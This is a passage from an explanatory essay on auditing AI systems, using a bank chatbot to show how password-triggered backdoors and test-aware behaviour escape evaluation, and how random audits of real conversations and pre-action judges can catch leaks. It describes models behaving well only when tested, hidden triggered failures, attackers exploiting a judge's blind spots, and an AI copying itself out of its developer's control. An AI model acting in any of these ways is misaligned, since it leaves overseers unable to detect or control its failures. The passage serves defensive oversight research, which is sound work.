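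The bank could reword each message a few times and compare the replies. This may defeat a password that has to match exactly. But the rewordings all stay close to the original message, and an attacker can make the model fail on all the messages close to it without noticeably lowering average accuracy. If the chatbot leaks whenever a customer mentions a particular village, every faithful rewording will still mention the village and cause the same leak. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make the same objection to randomised smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over small random changes to the input. They leave open whether wider classes of real-world tasks have a suitable structure.

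### Auditing real use

A test can also miss a system's failures without a secret password being involved, if the system behaves well whenever it is being tested. Models can sometimes tell tests from real use. In the 2026 experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model could usually tell a real coding episode from a crudely simulated one. A chatbot that leaked only in real use could have a failure mass of zero in the test and 10% after release, and more test conversations of the same kind would not reveal the leak.

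The bank can avoid this problem by sampling from real use. After each conversation, it selects that conversation for audit with probability a, and a judge checks the recorded replies. The selection has to use random numbers that the chatbot can't predict. The chatbot then can't behave well only in audited conversations, because they are selected after it replies. The judge must look at the original record, since rerunning the conversation would give the chatbot another chance to recognise a test.

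If the judge makes no mistakes, each leaking conversation is caught with probability a. The first one caught is number k with probability

(1 − a)^(k − 1) × a,

and the average value of k is 1/a. This doesn't depend on how rare the leaks are, what triggers them, or whether someone has placed them deliberately.

| Audit rate | Audits per million conversations | Average number of leaks up to the first one caught | Leaks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
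|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 299 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 | 29 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 2 | 5 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

If a month of auditing at 1% finds nothing, the bank can say with 95% confidence that there were fewer than 299 leaks that month. It can't conclude anything about a password that nobody has used yet. A judge who misses 20% of the leaks in the audited sample raises the average number of leaks up to and including the first one caught from 100 to 125.

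Auditing works well when each failure does limited harm and the bank can fix the cause after catching one. It does little to stop an attacker who needs only one success, because a 1% audit would miss that conversation 99% of the time. Even if the bank audits every conversation, the first leak has already happened by the time the judge reviews it.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, another part of the research agenda, describes a similar limit on online training, in which developers keep training a system on the cases it encounters in use. This can keep the average error low, but single errors can still occur, and in some settings one error could cause large-scale harm, for example if an AI system that does research copies itself out of its developer's control. UK AISI therefore asks whether similar techniques could work on candidate actions before the system carries them out.

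For the bank, this would mean having a judge check every reply before the customer sees it and every payment before the money moves. The judge could then stop even the first attempted leak. But a judge with 80% sensitivity would still miss one in five random leaks, and an attacker who knew what it tended to miss could get leaks through much more often.
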